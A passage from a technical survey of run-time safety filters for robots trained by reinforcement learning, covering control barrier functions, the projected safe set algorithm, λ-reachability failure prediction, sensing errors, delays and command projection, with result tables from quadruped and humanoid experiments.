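Here c is positive in a collision, g is zero or less at the goal, and s′ is the next state. V is zero or less only if the fast policy will reach the goal without a collision. When V rises to −0.05, the program searches for the velocity that brings the robot closest to its goal while keeping V below that threshold, and the recovery policy follows that velocity. This network is easier to learn than FAITH's critic because it estimates what one particular policy will do rather than the best the robot could do.

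All the learning took place in simulation. The table compares the fast policy alone, the complete system and a constrained reinforcement learning algorithm among densely packed obstacles, with three training runs for each.

| Controller | Reached goal | Collided | Ran out of time | Average speed when successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast policy alone | 77.3% | 21.7% | 1.0% | 2.39 m/s |
| Constrained learning | 77.4% | 9.1% | 13.5% | 1.41 m/s |
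| Both policies with the switch | 79.1% | 5.7% | 15.2% | 2.08 m/s |

The switch prevented about three-quarters of the collisions, but the robot reached its goal only slightly more often, because most of the runs that would have ended in a collision ran out of time instead. According to He and colleagues, dense obstacles can trap the robot, like the pillar in the earlier example. In the physical tests, the robot succeeded in at least 9 of 10 runs at each of three sites.

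### The safe set algorithm and conflicting constraints

The second study extends the *safe set algorithm*, which Liu and Masayoshi Tomizuka introduced in 2014. It is a close relative of the control barrier function. In the notation used here, the two conditions are:

- CBF: dh/dt ≥ −αh, at every state.
- Safe set algorithm: dh/dt ≥ η whenever h ≤ 0, where η is a positive constant.

The safe set algorithm does nothing until the robot reaches the edge of the safe set, and then makes it retreat at a fixed minimum rate, η. Suppose a robot drives at a wall at 1.0 m/s and must stay at least 5 cm away. The CBF filter with α = 2 per second starts to slow the robot 55 cm from the wall. The safe set algorithm with η = 0.5 m/s lets it continue at full speed until it is 5 cm away, then makes it back away at that rate or faster.

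A robot that controls forces can't reverse so abruptly. For such robots, the algorithm replaces h with h + k·dh/dt, which reaches zero sooner when the robot approaches quickly. Keeping this new function at zero or more is equivalent to dh/dt ≥ −h/k, the barrier condition with α = 1/k.

Chen, Sun and Liu (2025), in *Dexterous Safe Control for Humanoids in Cluttered Environments*, applied the algorithm to each part of a G1's body. They modelled the robot as 19 spheres. With ten obstacles, this gives 190 pairs to keep apart, plus 29 pairs of body parts that could hit each other. With this many constraints, the quadratic program often has no solution. They distinguish three causes:

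- An obstacle may be moving towards a robot that has no room left, so that a collision is unavoidable.
- The constraints may contradict each other although a safe action exists. A hand between two shelves can be too close to both, so that one constraint demands movement up and the other movement down. The hand could slide out sideways.
- A hand may be unable to move away as fast as its constraint requires. Its top speed depends on the pose of the arm, so a retreat speed that is possible with one arm extended may be impossible for the other hand if that arm is less extended.

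Their remedy, the projected safe set algorithm, solves two problems in turn. The first finds the smallest total relaxation of the constraints that permits at least one action. The second finds the action closest to the proposed one that satisfies the relaxed constraints. RL-CBF used a slack variable to combine both steps in a single objective, which needs a suitable weight.

Suppose each shelf's constraint requires the hand to move away at 0.5 m/s, while the operator pushes it up at 1.0 m/s. The two-step method stops vertical movement but lets the hand slide out. A one-step method with a weight of 10 lets the hand rise at 0.09 m/s, because it gives up some safety to follow the operator's command more closely. In simulation, the two-step method kept violations lower than the one-step method did at that weight, and needed no tuning. A filter that let the original command through whenever it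 found no solution caused collisions.

An operator wearing a headset guided the physical G1's arms into a cabinet while the filter corrected the joint velocities. The filter prevented collisions during deliberately risky movements, although it had to relax some constraints. Chen and colleagues state that once the filter relaxes constraints, they can't limit the size of a violation, and safety is no longer guaranteed.

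Muraccioli and colleagues also measured how often constraints conflict. On uneven ground in simulation, the infeasibility rate was about 5% for the torque version of their filter and 11% for the acceleration version. When no solution existed, the robot either damped its joints or returned to the policy's clamped torque, and the choice made no significant difference to how long the robot lasted. They suggest that future work rank joint position and collision constraints above torque and velocity constraints.

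*SPARK* (2025), a toolkit by Yifan Sun, Rui Chen, Changliu Liu and others, provides safe-control algorithms and simulated test tasks for humanoids. The paper leaves adding safe reinforcement learning to future work.

### Predicting a failure

A switch like that of He and colleagues depends on prediction, which is the subject of the third study. In *λ-Reachability*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a network to estimate the worst danger a G1 will face if it keeps following its current policy. The usual method updates each estimate from the estimate one step later, so information about a fall moves back only one step per update. Their method instead uses the worst danger recorded over the next n steps, with n drawn at random for each update. The average n is 1/(1 − λ), or 100 steps when λ is 0.99.

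After the n steps, the program adds the network's own estimate of what follows, with probability δⁿ, where δ is slightly below 1. The updates then converge without the discounting that makes distant danger look harmless, and the result approaches the correct value as λ approaches 1.

The network was trained in simulation and then applied to recordings of a physical G1. In one test someone pushed the robot, and in the other someone threw balls at it. The table gives the share of states that the network rated safe even though a failure followed.

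| Test | One-step method, simulation | λ = 0.99, simulation | One-step method, robot | λ = 0.99, robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance | 49.3% | 0.2% | 45.2% | 20.3% |
| Thrown balls | 60.5% | 6.1% | 72.2% | 30.5% |

The new method was much better than the old one everywhere, but it missed far more danger on the robot than in simulation. In the balance test, a λ of 0.5, which gives an average lookahead of only two steps, did slightly better on the robot (18.8%) and much worse in simulation (31.9%). Chen and colleagues suggest that noise in the robot's own joint and balance readings makes long predictions unreliable. The ball test used motion capture to track the ball, so a robot using its own camera could do worse.

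These studies use reinforcement learning in different ways:

| Study and robot | What it adds at run time | Role of reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Muraccioli and colleagues, H1 and Kinova arm | CBF filter on motor commands | Trained the policy |
| Yang and colleagues (SHIELD), G1 | CBF filter on walking commands | Trained the walking policy |
| He and colleagues (Agile But Safe), Go1 | Learned switch, no barrier | Trained both policies, and supplied the method for training the switch |
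| Chen and colleagues (projected safe set algorithm), G1 | Filter on joint velocities | None, since an operator guided the arms |
| Chen and colleagues (λ-reachability), G1 | Warning of failure, no filter | Trained the policy, and supplied the method for training the predictor |

### Between updates, and late ones

SHIELD's guarantee covers only the moments when the filter checks the robot. A robot walking at 0.6 m/s moves 6 mm between checks at 100 Hz and 1.5 mm at 400 Hz. These distances are small for avoiding a person, but a foot hitting the ground can change the forces on a joint between checks. In simulations of the projected safe set algorithm, the hand went slightly past its margin because of the time step. None of the studies separately measured the effect of the time step on a physical robot.

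One remedy is to use the margins of Breeden and colleagues, described in the first section, which Yang and colleagues mention but do not use. Another is to run the loop faster, but on the H1, rates above 400 Hz caused delays in the robot's software that would have made the commands late.

When commands are delayed, the filter corrects for a state the robot has already left. Suppose a robot is 0.3 m from a wall and approaching it at 0.5 m/s, and commands take 0.1 s to arrive. With α at 2 per second, the filter allows up to 0.6 m/s. By the time the command takes effect, the robot is 0.25 m away and the limit is 0.5 m/s. If the delay is known, the filter can predict where the robot will be and test the command against that position.

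Observers also add a delay, because they smooth their estimates to suppress noise. An observer with a time constant of 20 ms still misses 88% of the new force 2.5 ms after a foot lands. Force sensors in the feet would react faster than an estimate from the joints. Muraccioli and colleagues think the observer's lag probably contributed to the H1's remaining velocity violations. They prove that if the resulting error in acceleration is at most ε, a joint that starts within its velocity limit can exceed it by at most ε/λ. With ε at 10 rad/s² and λ at 20 per second, that is 0.5 rad/s. The real H1 was also more than 8 kg heavier than the manufacturer's model, so they corrected the model by hand and relied on the observer to compensate for the remaining error.

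### Errors in sensing

If a sensor places a wall 0.1 m further away than it is, the filter uses the wrong position and lets the robot drive into the wall. The simplest remedy is to subtract the largest likely error from h, which reduces the robot's usable space by 0.1 m. This doesn't work when the error keeps growing, as it does when a robot estimates its position from its own movements.

Cheng, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *CMP*, measured the effect of such errors on a simulated Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, with an arm on its back. The robot had to follow a path with its hand for 13 seconds without entering an unsafe state. With accurate sensing, it succeeded in 85% of runs without a filter and 96% with a learned control barrier function. With sensor errors like those of a failing position estimate, the barrier function still helped, but success fell to 20% with it and 7% without it.

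No safety margin helps if the sensors miss an object altogether, because the filter has no barrier function h for it. In a dim corridor, the Go1 robot used by He and colleagues collided with an object that its camera system had failed to detect. They suggest adding more cameras, which would also cover the robot's sides and back.

### Commands and states outside the training data

A filter can prevent a collision but leave the robot in a situation the policy wasn't trained on, and the policy's next action may then make the robot fall. A filter that modifies the commands sent to the policy can also cause this by replacing an ordinary walking command with an unusual one.

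Cheng and colleagues tested this on the physical Go2, running each of 15 tasks three times. Familiar tasks mostly had targets in front of the robot, while unfamiliar ones included fast jumps and targets beside or behind it. The table gives the share of trials in which the robot stayed safe.

| Commands | No filter | Learned CBF | CMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 80% | 80% | 100% |
| Moderately unfamiliar | 0% | 60% | 93% |
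| Extremely unfamiliar | 0% | 40% | 87% |

CMP, the paper's own method, replaces each command with a similar one that the policy has learned to execute well. One network compresses the command into a low-dimensional vector, z. During training, another network estimates how likely the robot is to stay safe, and the program arranges the vectors so that riskier commands have a greater length ‖z‖. On the robot, the program only has to shorten any z longer than a limit R, which takes almost no time. The whole controller took 2.99 ms per step, compared with 2.97 ms without a filter and 5.36 ms with the learned CBF.

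The robot often survives by not reaching its commanded target. In simulation, when the target was behind the robot, CMP raised survival from 5% to 47%, but the hand was on average 79 cm from the target. A smaller R raised survival to 82% but increased the hand's error on familiar tasks from 4.5 to 15.6 cm. The shortened command is also not guaranteed to be safe, and the physical robot failed in 3 of 45 trials.

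### Benefits and costs of a run-time filter

A run-time filter's main advantage is that it works with policies its designers did not train. The Kinova's policy came from another group, and SHIELD also ran with the G1's built-in walking controller. An engineer can add an obstacle or tighten a limit without retraining anything.

The H1 results also show why training alone may not be enough. The robot's policy was trained with torque limits but exceeded them about three times a second in simulation and nine times a second on the physical robot.

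A barrier filter is easier to inspect than a policy because each constraint represents one limit, and people can log which constraints were active and how much they changed the command. In the cabinet test, the operator's headset highlighted the obstacles that had triggered a correction. A learned switch outputs only a single number, without a reason for it.

Solving the quadratic program takes less than 15% of the H1's control period. Getting information about the surroundings takes longer. The camera network in Agile But Safe takes 9 ms per image, during which a robot moving at 3.1 m/s covers 2.8 cm. SHIELD updates its error estimate only every 1.2 seconds, during which a robot walking at 0.6 m/s covers 0.7 m.

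The evidence is mixed on how well filters work with policies trained without them. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues' drone oscillated when they added a filter after training. The H1 lasted about 10 to 11 s on uneven ground with or without a filter, but this was in simulation, and the robot usually fell or broke a limit within seconds either way. Retraining the policy with the filter on, as in *Filter-Aware Fine-Tuning*, addresses this problem but loses part of the advantage of adding a filter to an existing policy.

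A filter also enforces its limits when breaking one would do less harm. The H1's torque limits protect its motors, but a robot falling towards a person might need more torque than those limits allow. FAITH could let its robot fall away from people because its designers had decided that only people needed protection. The designer of a filter with fixed limits on every joint must also decide in advance what needs protection.
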